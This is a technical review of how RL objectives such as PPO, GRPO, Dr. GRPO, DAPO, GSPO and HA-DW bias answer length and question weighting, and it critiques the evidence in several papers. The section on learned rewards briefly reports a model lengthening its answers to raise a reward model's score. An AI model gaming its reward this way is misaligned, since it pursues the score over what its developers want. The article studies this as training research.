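Suppose the value model's prediction hardly changes along the answer, so that the only large error is the final one, $R$. The last token then gets an advantage of $R$, the one before it $\lambda R$, and so on back. With λ at 0.95, a common choice, a token 50 places from the end gets only 8% of $R$. However long the answer, the advantages add up to at most $20R$. Averaged over $T$ tokens, the loss is therefore roughly

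$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

If $R$ is −0.5, a 100-token answer has an average loss of about 0.1 and a 1,000-token answer about 0.01. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer answers when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

At λ = 1, every token gets the full $R$, and the average no longer depends on length. But the value model's small errors accumulate along the answer, up to an amount proportional to its length. Fatemi and colleagues found that this made training slow and unstable, and recommend keeping λ below 1.

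### Four problems the model could not solve

To isolate the effect, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, on four olympiad problems. They chose problems that the model failed even with extensive sampling, so every answer earned a reward of −0.5. During training, answers grew longer and the loss fell.

The reward never varied, so the model could not have learned from it that longer answers were better. This run is therefore unusually direct evidence of a bias from the algorithm, though it covers only one small model on four problems. The correlation between loss and length is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula makes the average loss shrink whenever answers get longer, whatever the reason.

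The growth also depends on an error in the value model. If the model predicted −0.5 exactly, $R$ would be zero and the push would stop. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions don't reach −0.5 in practice, because a penalty for changing the value model too quickly keeps them between zero and the true reward.

GRPO behaved differently on four unsolvable problems. When all the answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains. The model's answers soon fell below 80 tokens. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short answers incur a smaller penalty, but the penalty is zero at the reference model, where training began, so an exact penalty would have kept the model there. The drop in length probably has more to do with how the program estimated the penalty.

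Their theory also implies that training a model on problems it can sometimes solve should shorten its answers. PPO training on eight such problems cut average length by 54% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy rose slightly because of a gain on a science and engineering test, but accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points on all three mathematics benchmarks. An unbiased method might also have shortened the answers. Before this training, the smaller model's correct answers to one set of mathematics problems averaged about 3,500 tokens and its wrong ones 11,500, so making correct answers more likely would by itself shorten the average answer.

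### Which account explains what

Fatemi and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues considered only the denominator. A longer answer's sum is divided by a larger number, but it also has more terms. This is true of the loss's value, since at the start of an update, a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 contributes 0.58 to GRPO's loss whether it has 100 tokens or 1,000. But training follows the loss's gradient, where each token's weight is still ten times smaller in the longer answer. Fatemi and colleagues use the same ratio of lengths in their proof that GRPO reinforces short correct answers more strongly than long ones.

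For wrong answers, proponents of this view instead argue that a negative advantage makes the token that ended the answer less likely, so the model tends to continue. This is incomplete, because the same update also makes the earlier tokens less likely, and each of those tokens continued the answer instead of ending it.

A simple case shows how the two halves add up. Suppose the policy has a 1% chance of stopping at each token, so answers average 100 tokens, and every answer ends with the same error, $R = -1$. Length has no effect on the reward, so an unbiased update would not change the chance of stopping. The table gives the average push on the log-odds of stopping, where negative numbers mean longer answers.

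| Setting | Loss divided by a constant (100) | Loss divided by each answer's length |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0 | −0.037 |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.008 | −0.043 |

When λ is 1 and the divisor is constant, the two halves cancel exactly. Dividing by each answer's length breaks this cancellation because it gives more weight to short answers, where the model stopped early. Lowering λ also breaks it, because most of the penalty then falls on the final token and little on the earlier tokens that continued the answer.

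GRPO gives every token the same advantage, which corresponds to the row for λ = 1, so Liu and colleagues' explanation fits it better. Both mechanisms operate in PPO, and in this example dividing by length has the larger effect. Fatemi and colleagues proved that setting λ to 1 makes the average loss independent of length, but this doesn't remove the bias if the code still divides by length. Their theorem assumes that division, so it can't be used to separate the two causes.

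### When right and wrong answers balance

The advantages in a GRPO group always sum to zero. In the group of eight, two answers at +1.73 balance six at −0.58. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the extra encouragement for short correct answers cancels the extra penalty on short wrong ones, leaving no net push on length. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias fairly unimportant in GRPO because positive and negative contributions generally balance.

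*Cliff* (2026) uses the fact that advantages sum to zero to derive that GRPO lengthens answers only if the correct ones are already longer than the wrong ones. It concludes that a model can't exploit length alone.

That conclusion holds for a policy whose tendency to stop is the same in every situation, but a model can behave differently when it is stuck. Once its reasoning has gone wrong, nearly every continuation gets a negative advantage, with few correct answers to offset it. The division then makes wrong answers longer and correct ones shorter, and the overall average length may not show either change.

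*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) provides some evidence of such a split. Wrong answers became much longer than right ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO's averaging or with another method that divides by answer length. Training was also unstable on this model, but not on a model distilled from R1. The base model's answers to a single prompt varied more in length, with a standard deviation of 110% of the mean compared with 45% for the distilled model, and greater variation in length makes the weights more unequal.

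Another check is to remove wrong answers from training. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. When the model learned from both right and wrong answers, using either GRPO or a simpler method, its wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially. When it learned only from correct answers, the length of its wrong answers stayed roughly level. But with the simpler method, the model solved 66% of test puzzles after training on both kinds of answer and 54% after training only on correct ones, so it also learned something useful from wrong answers. Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to dividing the penalty among more tokens in longer answers, though they didn't test a version without that division.

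A limit on length can outweigh any such push. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained models with an 8,192-token limit and tested them with and without it. On a set of competition problems, the limit lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.9 points if it had trained only on wrong answers, and by 1.3 points if it had trained only on correct ones. This difference fits the idea that wrong answers encourage length. However, the limit lowered the same model's accuracy by 16 points before any of this training, so even training only on wrong answers had made it less dependent on long answers.

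### Averaging over all tokens

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, divides the summed token losses by the total number of tokens in the group instead of averaging within each answer first. All tokens in a group then have the same divisor, so a long wrong answer no longer gets a lighter penalty per token.

*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that DAPO's loss introduces a different bias. If wrong answers average 1,000 tokens and correct ones 500, the wrong answers get twice the weight in the update, because they contain more tokens for the same total advantage. DAPO's loss does have this property, but so does the exact gradient. Within one group, DAPO's update is the exact one multiplied by a single number. It differs from the exact gradient mostly between prompts, because prompts with long answers have more tokens in total and so get less weight.

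Being closer to the exact gradient doesn't guarantee better results. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds of averaging with their own, which averages tokens separately over the correct and the wrong answers and weights the two parts by the number of answers in each. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks at the end of training:

| Model and training problems | Average within each answer (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) | Balanced |
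|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

GRPO's averaging beat DAPO's in three of the four cases, but DAPO's won three of the four when the comparison used each run's best point in training. The balanced version did well but was not always best. Huang and colleagues find that averaging over all tokens helps when answer lengths vary widely and hurts when right and wrong answers differ greatly in length.

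*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for people who train models, attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens and recommends averaging within each answer. Liu, Chen and colleagues advise the reverse. The guide describes a long wrong answer whose penalty is spread thinly over its tokens, but that happens when averaging within each answer, the method it recommends.

### A correction that lengthens answers

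GSPO, another 2025 method, uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio on a similar scale for long and short answers, but it also brings back the division by length in the gradient. Because GSPO clips whole answers, a clipped answer contributes nothing to the update. Developers commonly set the clipping limits unevenly, and Liu, Yin and colleagues report that these settings remove more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and the division by length favours the shorter ones.

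They used both methods to train a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, changing only the loss. Its answers grew longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Their remedy multiplies each answer's term by the answer's length, which cancels the division. On text problems, it raised the average length from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%, and the larger model's average on two competition sets rose from 68% to 80%.

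So removing the division shortened wrong answers in the Dr. GRPO experiment and lengthened answers here. The two results are compatible because the direction of the bias depends on whether penalties or rewards dominate the update. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a case outside mathematics, where a model must pick out every object in a crowded image. Early in training, shorter outputs more often earned a positive advantage, and averaging within each answer pushed the model to report fewer objects. Dividing by a constant instead removed that source of bias.

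The loss is only one influence on answer length. With GSPO, adding harder mathematics problems to the image-and-text model's training data made its answers grow instead of shrink. In preliminary runs by Nohara and colleagues, answers shortened when the program made many updates from each batch and lengthened when it made only one. A change in length during training is therefore weak evidence of a biased loss unless the run is compared with another that differs only in the loss.

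Longer answers aren't reliably more accurate. When Nohara and colleagues used length penalties of different strengths, accuracy usually peaked at an intermediate length. One model solved 19.5% of a set of competition problems with no penalty, when its answers were over 12,000 tokens long, and 24.7% with a penalty that reduced them to about 6,600.

### With learned rewards

GRPO's formula doesn't require a verifiable reward. With a reward model, a "wrong" answer is one that scores below its group's average, and a long one still gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Reward models give continuous scores, as Mu and colleagues point out, so a group's scores seldom tie and nearly every group produces an update. At least one of the PPO programs that divide by length, OpenRLHF, was built for RLHF, so the bias has probably affected preference training too.

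The size of this distortion in preference learning is unknown. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a learned reward doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The paper attributes the growth to the reward, which the model could raise by writing more than necessary. Rescaling the rewards held length at 1,178 tokens, while the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This suggests that the reward model's preference for long answers mattered more in this run than the loss's division by answer length.

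*GIFT* (2025) compares GRPO with a different objective on learned rewards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO's answers were shorter, at 2,203 tokens against 4,291. But *GIFT* also adjusts its rewards for length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. A clean test would train two models on the same prompts and the same learned reward, one with the division and one without it.

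DPO raises the opposite concern, that long answers receive too much of the gradient. Some researchers argue that this happens because the loss compares the log-probabilities of whole answers, which are sums over tokens. DPO's derivation requires the sum, so dividing it by answer length to correct the problem would take training away from DPO's stated objective. The division also weakens the KL penalty, according to *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026). Scores fell markedly on two chat benchmarks when the division was added to that paper's own variant of DPO.

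## The view that group-based training misweights easy and hard questions

Besides dividing by answer length, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right or nearly all are wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that dividing by it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, an effect they call question-level difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions.

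With eight answers and a reward of 1 or 0, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone correct answer gets 2.65 times the advantage of a correct answer in an evenly split group. Without division by the standard deviation, the two advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.75. Normalising advantages is common in reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues note, but programs usually do it across a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative weights of the questions.

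### From success rate to arcsine

The advantages show the weight on each answer, but what matters for a question is the whole group's update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and answer length. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, the update is

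$$\text{GRPO: } \sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-), \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-), \qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

GRPO and Dr. GRPO both learn most from a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, and nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. For the same difference between right and wrong answers, a group with one correct answer in eight produces an update 66% as large as an even split under GRPO, and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO. GRPO therefore favours very easy and very hard questions only relative to Dr. GRPO.

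To see which objective each method climbs, let $p$ be the model's success rate on the question. The average of $\nabla\log\pi$ is $\nabla p/p$ over correct answers and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones, so the difference between them averages $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. In a large group, σ approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big), \qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \nabla p$$

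Dr. GRPO therefore optimizes the average success rate, while GRPO optimizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. Bay and Yearick credit the arcsine result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long used the same function to even out the variance of proportions.

On the arcsine scale, raising a question's success rate from 1% to 5% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 62%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every question, so the choice between them matters when training stops early or when progress on one question hinders progress on another. For example, if an update added 1 percentage point to the success rate on a question the model solves 5% of the time and subtracted 2 points on one it solves half the time, the average success rate would fall, but GRPO's objective would rise slightly, by about 0.004. This is a bias relative to the gradient of the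 success rate, though someone who cares more about unsolved problems than about average accuracy might prefer it.

The effect is much weaker at the group sizes that developers use. With very large groups, a point gained on a question with a 5% success rate counts 2.3 times as much as a point gained on one with a 50% success rate. With groups of eight answers, it counts 1.3 times as much, and no question can count more than about 1.4 times as much. The effect shrinks because all eight answers to a hard question are usually wrong, and then there is no update.

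Bay and Yearick estimated the overall shift with Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. Problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would account for 13.9% of the total update under Dr. GRPO and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% under Dr. GRPO and 17.0% under GRPO.

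The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own one-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the initially hardest quarter was 99% under GRPO and 88% under Dr. GRPO. Part of this gap may just reflect faster training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is never more than 0.5. This at least doubles the length of every step unless the learning rate is lowered to match. The problems also shared no parameters, so the simulation could not test the case where the choice of objective matters most, when progress on one problem makes another worse.

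### When every answer gets the same reward

GRPO ignores groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong. A model that solves a question 10% of the time will get all eight answers wrong in 43% of groups. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study the groups that GRPO keeps and argue that models learn too little from hard questions, which is nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues concluded.

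Each remaining group contains at least one correct answer, so its mean reward overstates the model's ability. On average the baseline is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{baseline}\mid\text{mixed group}] = \frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $G = 8$, this is 0.1/0.57, or about 0.18, but the right baseline is 0.10. Every advantage in these groups is therefore too low, by 0.08 on average. The error has the opposite sign for easy questions and is zero at $p = 0.5$.

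Yang and colleagues concede that the error is also zero for every question if the average includes unanimous groups, because the group's mean is then an unbiased estimate of $p$. This weakens their case considerably, because the gradient averages over all groups. The table compares the average advantage in mixed groups, before division by the standard deviation, with its true value, which is $1-p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one.

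| Success rate | Average baseline | Correct answer's advantage, as a share of its true value | Wrong answer's advantage, as a share of its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 87.5% | 168% |
| 30% | 0.32 | 87.5% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| 90% | 0.82 | 168% | 87.5% |

If the average includes the unanimous groups, whose advantages are zero, every percentage in the last two columns becomes 87.5%. At a 10% success rate, for example, the excessive penalties on wrong answers in mixed groups exactly offset the missing penalties in all-wrong groups.

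Yang and colleagues emphasise the low advantage of correct answers to hard questions. Their formula for it is

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}$$

The factor $(G-1)/G$, which is 7/8 for every question here, is a harmless constant that comes from including each answer in its own baseline. The only other error comes from dividing by $1-p^{G-1}$, which changes the result by one part in ten million at $p = 0.1$. For all questions with success rates below 50%, the result falls short of the true value by between 11.8% and 12.5%. Raising the learning rate by a seventh would cancel the uniform part of this shortfall and leave almost no error. The same is true of wrong answers to easy questions, the other case that Yang and colleagues stress.

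So the theorem is correct about mixed groups, but it doesn't show that training underweights hard questions. A program that resampled each question until it got a mixed group would overweight hard ones. It would multiply the weight of a question with a 10% success rate by 1.76 and barely change the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the shortfall depend on difficulty. Advantages in a group of eight are capped at 2.65, whereas the large-group formula gives a correct answer an advantage of 3 at a 10% success rate and 9.9 at 1%. This is a shortfall relative to the arcsine objective, but if the target is the plain success rate, the cap removes some of the extra weight that Liu and colleagues object to. The two papers reach opposite conclusions partly because they use different targets.

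Yang and colleagues also looked for the bias in data. They picked 200 questions on which Qwen3-4B-Base had given exactly one correct or exactly one wrong answer out of eight, then sampled 128 answers to each. If the small groups had understated the advantage of the lone answer, answers of that kind should have been rarer than one in eight in the larger sample. They were rarer for only 72 of the 200 questions. The test shows that a lone correct answer in eight often comes from a question that is easier than it looks. It doesn't refute the theorem, because the theorem averages over groups for a fixed question, while the researchers selected questions whose groups had the most lopsided usable results.

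### A correction that favours hard questions

The proposed remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), keeps a running estimate of how often the model has been right in recent batches. If a group scores below that estimate, HA-DW raises the weight of its correct answers relative to its wrong ones. If the group scores above it, HA-DW does the reverse. The multiplier is $\lambda e^{\pm d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the group's score and the running estimate. Suppose the model has lately been right half the time and gets one answer in eight right on a new question. With λ at 1.3, one of the two best settings tested, HA-DW multiplies the correct answer's advantage by 1.9 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.9.

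The gains are consistent. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 25.7% | 27.1% |

Adding HA-DW to GSPO and DAPO also raised scores by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On one benchmark sorted by difficulty, the smaller Qwen model improved by 3.4 points on hard problems and barely changed on the others. HA-DW lengthens answers, but it still gained 1.5 points when both methods could generate only 120 million tokens in training.

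These gains probably do not come from removing the bias in the baseline. Doubling the group to 16 answers cuts the baseline's error at a 10% success rate by about 70%, from 0.076 to 0.023. Yet in Yang and colleagues' comparison, groups of 16 raised the smaller Qwen model's average by only half a point, to 47.0%, while HA-DW with groups of eight raised it to 48.7%. They present this as evidence that HA-DW is more efficient than extra sampling. A simpler explanation is that the model benefits from more emphasis on hard questions, whether or not the original weights were biased.

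### The case for dividing

That explanation would also support GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which shifts weight the same way. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead defend the division as a way to choose the step size for each question. Gradient methods can safely take longer steps where the objective curves less. Ge and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy and questions with a single correct answer, that a question's curvature is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$, the variance of its reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore lengthens the steps on questions where the objective curves least.

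Their main theorem also assumes exact gradients and questions whose updates don't interfere with one another. It gives GRPO a better convergence guarantee than the undivided method if the standard deviation, averaged over questions and training steps, is below 0.4. In a run with a 7-billion-parameter model, it fell below that level early and ended at about 0.19. But the guarantees are upper bounds on how slowly each method can converge, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method is faster in practice. The assumption about interference also failed during training, as updates for different questions went from nearly independent to increasingly coupled.

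Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and compared GRPO's division with no division and with division by one standard deviation for the whole batch. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO's division led no division by about 3 points on easy questions and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed but did not disappear.

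For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depended on the training questions. When the researchers trained it on the harder levels of a competition dataset, GRPO's division again did best on a separate test, although they ran this experiment only once. When they included the easier levels, most of which the model could already solve, the three methods differed by no more than the random variation between runs. Ge and colleagues explain that groups whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update, and that the few remaining questions had similar success rates, so dividing by each group's standard deviation was much like dividing by a constant.

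They also tested a version that samples questions with probability proportional to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides each question's update by that standard deviation. The two operations cancel on average, so this version maximises the plain success rate, as Dr. GRPO does, but keeps GRPO's step sizes. It had a small lead over the others on the largely solved training set. This suggests that the benefit of adaptive steps doesn't require the change of objective that Liu and colleagues criticise.

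### Right answers reached by luck

Extra weight on a rare correct answer is useful if the model found the answer by reasoning, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model may have guessed. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing would produce an average of four correct answers in a group of 16. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than chance, yet GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.87, nearly four times what it would get if half the answers were correct.

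Guessing is possible on open questions too. Wang and colleagues sorted about 7,400 problems from the MATH training set by the form of the answer and found that 56% had answers from a limited range, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. That range is often wide, so a random guess within the right category would be correct on only about 1.5% of problems overall. Always answering "2" would be correct on 2.7%. The ten most common answers together cover 20.6% of problems. Wang and colleagues report this as the score from guessing evenly among those answers, but a single such guess would score only about 2%.

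Lucky answers add noise, but they don't by themselves train the model to guess. If reasoning succeeds 60% of the time and guessing 25%, answers reached by reasoning get a higher advantage on average, so training makes reasoning more common. Guessing becomes more common only if the model's reasoning succeeds less often than guessing, and then following the exact gradient of the success rate would also increase guessing. The underlying fault is that the reward depends only on the final answer, not on how the model reached it. Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies the noise from lucky answers.

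Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct answer the same advantage $c$ and every wrong answer $-c$ times the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The size of a wrong answer's advantage therefore depends on the group's results, although they describe it as independent of them for all answers. For example, a lone wrong answer in a group of 16 gets $-15c$. By the same algebra as for GRPO, SignBalance shifts weight heavily towards easy questions. With groups of 16, a percentage point gained at a 95% success rate counts about ten times as much as one gained at 5%.

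With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignBalance averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, against 34.2% for GRPO. It scored higher than GRPO on AQuA, a multiple-choice test (35.4% against 29.5%), but lower on the open-answer MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%). The average gain shrank to 1 point for a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 37.8%, against 36.0% for an existing system on the same base model.

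Other results in the same comparison make it hard to conclude that the division is the problem. On AQuA, DAPO, which normally keeps the division, scored 36.2%, higher than SignBalance, while Dr. GRPO, which removes it, scored 26.0%, lower than GRPO. Across all eight benchmarks, GRPO and Dr. GRPO averaged 34.24% and 34.23% for the smallest model, and their averages differed by 0.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model.

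### When the reward is a score

Dividing by the standard deviation can hide how large a difference in learned reward is. This can't happen with right-or-wrong rewards, because a right answer's reward is always exactly 1 higher than a wrong answer's. Suppose four of eight answers suggest coffee, the other four suggest tea, and the learned reward is 0.85 higher for coffee, which corresponds to a 70 to 30 preference. The advantages are +1 for coffee and −1 for tea. They would be the same if the gap were 0.01, which corresponds to a preference of 50.25 to 49.75. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this matters only when the gap is about as small as the constant.) The division preserves the relative sizes of differences within a group but not between groups.

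This affects the final policy as well as the speed of training. Suppose the reference model suggests each drink equally often and β is 1. Under the exact objective, the trained policy suggests coffee 70% of the time if the gap is 0.85 and 50.25% of the time if it is 0.01. GRPO rescales the reward but not the KL penalty. With groups of eight, the reward's average push toward coffee balances the penalty when coffee's share reaches about 91%, for either gap. At lower values of β, the share is higher still. GRPO would amplify a reward model's slight preference for bold text in the same way on any prompt where the sampled answers were otherwise equally good.

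The error that Yang and colleagues describe matters less here. They extend their theorem to continuous rewards, but the extension assumes that training discards some groups, such as those whose scores are too close together. The baseline is unbiased if training uses every group, and learned scores rarely tie, so few groups would be discarded for having identical scores.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, ran into the loss of scale while trying to shorten a model's reasoning. Their reward isn't learned, but it has the same feature of differences that can be very small. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns between $1-\alpha$ and 1, with more for shorter answers. The setting α is supposed to control how much brevity matters. Now suppose that every answer to a question is correct and the rewards are spread evenly over that range. The mean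 is $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation is $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest answer's advantage is

$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}} = \sqrt3 \approx 1.73$$

and α has cancelled out. Without the division, the shortest answer would get 0.025 at α = 0.05 and 0.2 at α = 0.4, the lowest and highest settings they tried.

The pressure to shorten answers also varies across questions. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, most of the standard deviation comes from correctness, and at α = 0.05 the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by only about 0.1. In an all-correct group they differ by about 3.5. When Arora and Zanette trained with division by the standard deviation, answers shortened rapidly and accuracy fell sharply. They left the division out of their final method, which at α = 0.1 shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on one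 mathematics benchmark by 30% and lowered its accuracy by 1 point.

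## The view that preference learning should give way to explicit rules

Dr. GRPO, HA-DW and SignBalance each repair part of a training formula. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, argues that developers should instead write down their requirements and train models on those. On this view, preference learning has two limits. One is disagreement, because annotators split on 30–50% of subtle comparisons and more computing power doesn't make them agree. The other is algorithmic bias, by which Ball means the effects of answer length in PPO and GRPO and of question difficulty in GRPO. Researchers can correct for these effects, but the corrections add complexity and may cause new problems. Checking an answer against a rule, by contrast, becomes more accurate as models improve.

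The case for the disagreement ceiling is incomplete, because disagreement between annotators does not by itself limit the trained policy.

### Checking and correcting an answer

Suppose a model works out a value of 7.095 and then passes 7.1 to a calculator. In CAPE, a language model called the extractor turns the answer into a structured record of its calculations, claims, citations and tool calls. A short program then compares the number sent to the calculator with the number computed, and reports a violation. (CAPE stands for Capability Achievement via Policy Execution. The "policy" in the name is a rule of this kind, not the model in training.)

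Here the correct value is known, so the software replaces 7.1 with 7.095. If something is missing, such as a required disclosure, it inserts a template, and if the meaning has to change, a language model rewrites as little as possible. The software then checks the result again. Answers that pass, whether corrected or not, go into the training set, and the model learns to reproduce them by ordinary supervised training.

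A simple program cannot check whether an argument is valid. For requirements like this, experts label 500 to 1,000 examples using written descriptions of each score, and a model learns to grade answers the same way. The model must also list the faults it finds. A second model checks that those faults exist, which reduced invented faults from 19% to 4%.

### Agreement that a rule was broken

Ball had five annotators assess 500 model outputs in three ways. The statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

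| Task, with the paper's medical example | κ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Give an overall judgement ("Is this good medical advice?") | 0.42 | 63.2% |
| Check specific requirements (only approved drugs, with warnings about who should not take them) | 0.73 | 84.7% |
| Run the rule as a program and report the result | 0.98 | 98.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about human judgement because the program always gives the same verdict on the same input, so five people who run it should agree. The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is more informative, but the question and the amount of detail both changed. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. On a yes-or-no question, chance gives at least 50% agreement, so 63.2% agreement would mean a κ of at most 0.26. The annotators may have had more than two options, or the paper may define agreement differently.

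Annotators can agree that a model broke a rule and still disagree about whether the rule is right. Five annotators can all see that a model recommended a drug outside the hospital's approved list, for example, but disagree about whether the patient needed it. The rule's author has already decided that question for them, and even experts can decide it badly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 expert-written scoring guides from two benchmarks, one of them *GDPval*. Ten of the guides put more weight on requirements that an expert panel judged less essential.

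Disagreement also returns when people have to do the checking because a program can't. Experts who applied Ball's written descriptions reached an agreement (κ) of 0.73 on arguments, 0.71 on proofs and 0.68 on the correctness of code.

### The 81% reduction in violations

The main experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper names as Llama-4-8B-Instruct, to follow rules about calculator use, unsafe code and citations. These are the average shares of outputs that broke a rule:

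| Method | Violations |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 35.1% |
| DPO on human comparisons | 13.1% |
| PPO, rewarded for correct results | 11.6% |
| Self-critique against general principles | 10.1% |
| Self-critique against principles that match the rules | 7.5% |
| PPO, rewarded for passing the rules | 6.2% |
| DPO on comparisons labelled by the rules | 5.8% |
| CAPE with an open-weight extractor | 5.6% |
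| First of eight answers to pass the rules, with no training | 4.5% |
| CAPE with Claude Opus 4.5 as extractor | 2.5% |

The 81% reduction is the fall from 13.1% to 2.5%. The paper's abstract reports this reduction for 109,500 examples in six domains, but it comes from only three domains, which had 8,000 validation and test examples in total. The 109,500 figure also includes training data.

The score is how often outputs break the rules that CAPE trains on, and the paper describes no separate scorer, such as a person reading the answers. If the same extractor misses unsupported claims in both training and testing, the model can learn to make such claims without raising its violation rate. The paper also doesn't report whether the annotators who supplied DPO's comparisons knew the rules. If they judged general quality, DPO was scored on a different objective from the one it was trained on.

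DPO's result with different labels is the best evidence against a fixed ceiling for preference methods. When rules instead of people decided which answer was better, DPO's violation rate fell from 13.1% to 5.8%. That drop is more than two-thirds of CAPE's total improvement over DPO, and it didn't require changing the algorithm. Ball credits the rest of the improvement to the correction step. But CAPE with the open-weight extractor had a violation rate of 5.6%, almost the same as DPO with rule-based labels, so much of the rest may come from a stronger extractor.

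The results on arguments, proofs and code correctness are harder to dismiss, because CAPE's final answers were correct 8 to 10 percentage points more often than DPO's. A learned verifier also scored CAPE's answers higher, but that is expected because CAPE was trained against such a verifier.

All these results come from Ball's own company, Superficial Labs, which is also launching a public registry that tests models against such rules. The company released its rules and training settings but not the full training data or the trained models.

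### Rules do not determine the optimiser

The studies behind the algorithmic-bias ceiling used verifiable rewards, so their findings are not specific to preference learning. Ball acknowledges that reinforcement learning with such rewards inherits these biases. DPO, the main preference baseline in the experiments, has no advantages to normalise, so these biases can't explain its 13.1%.

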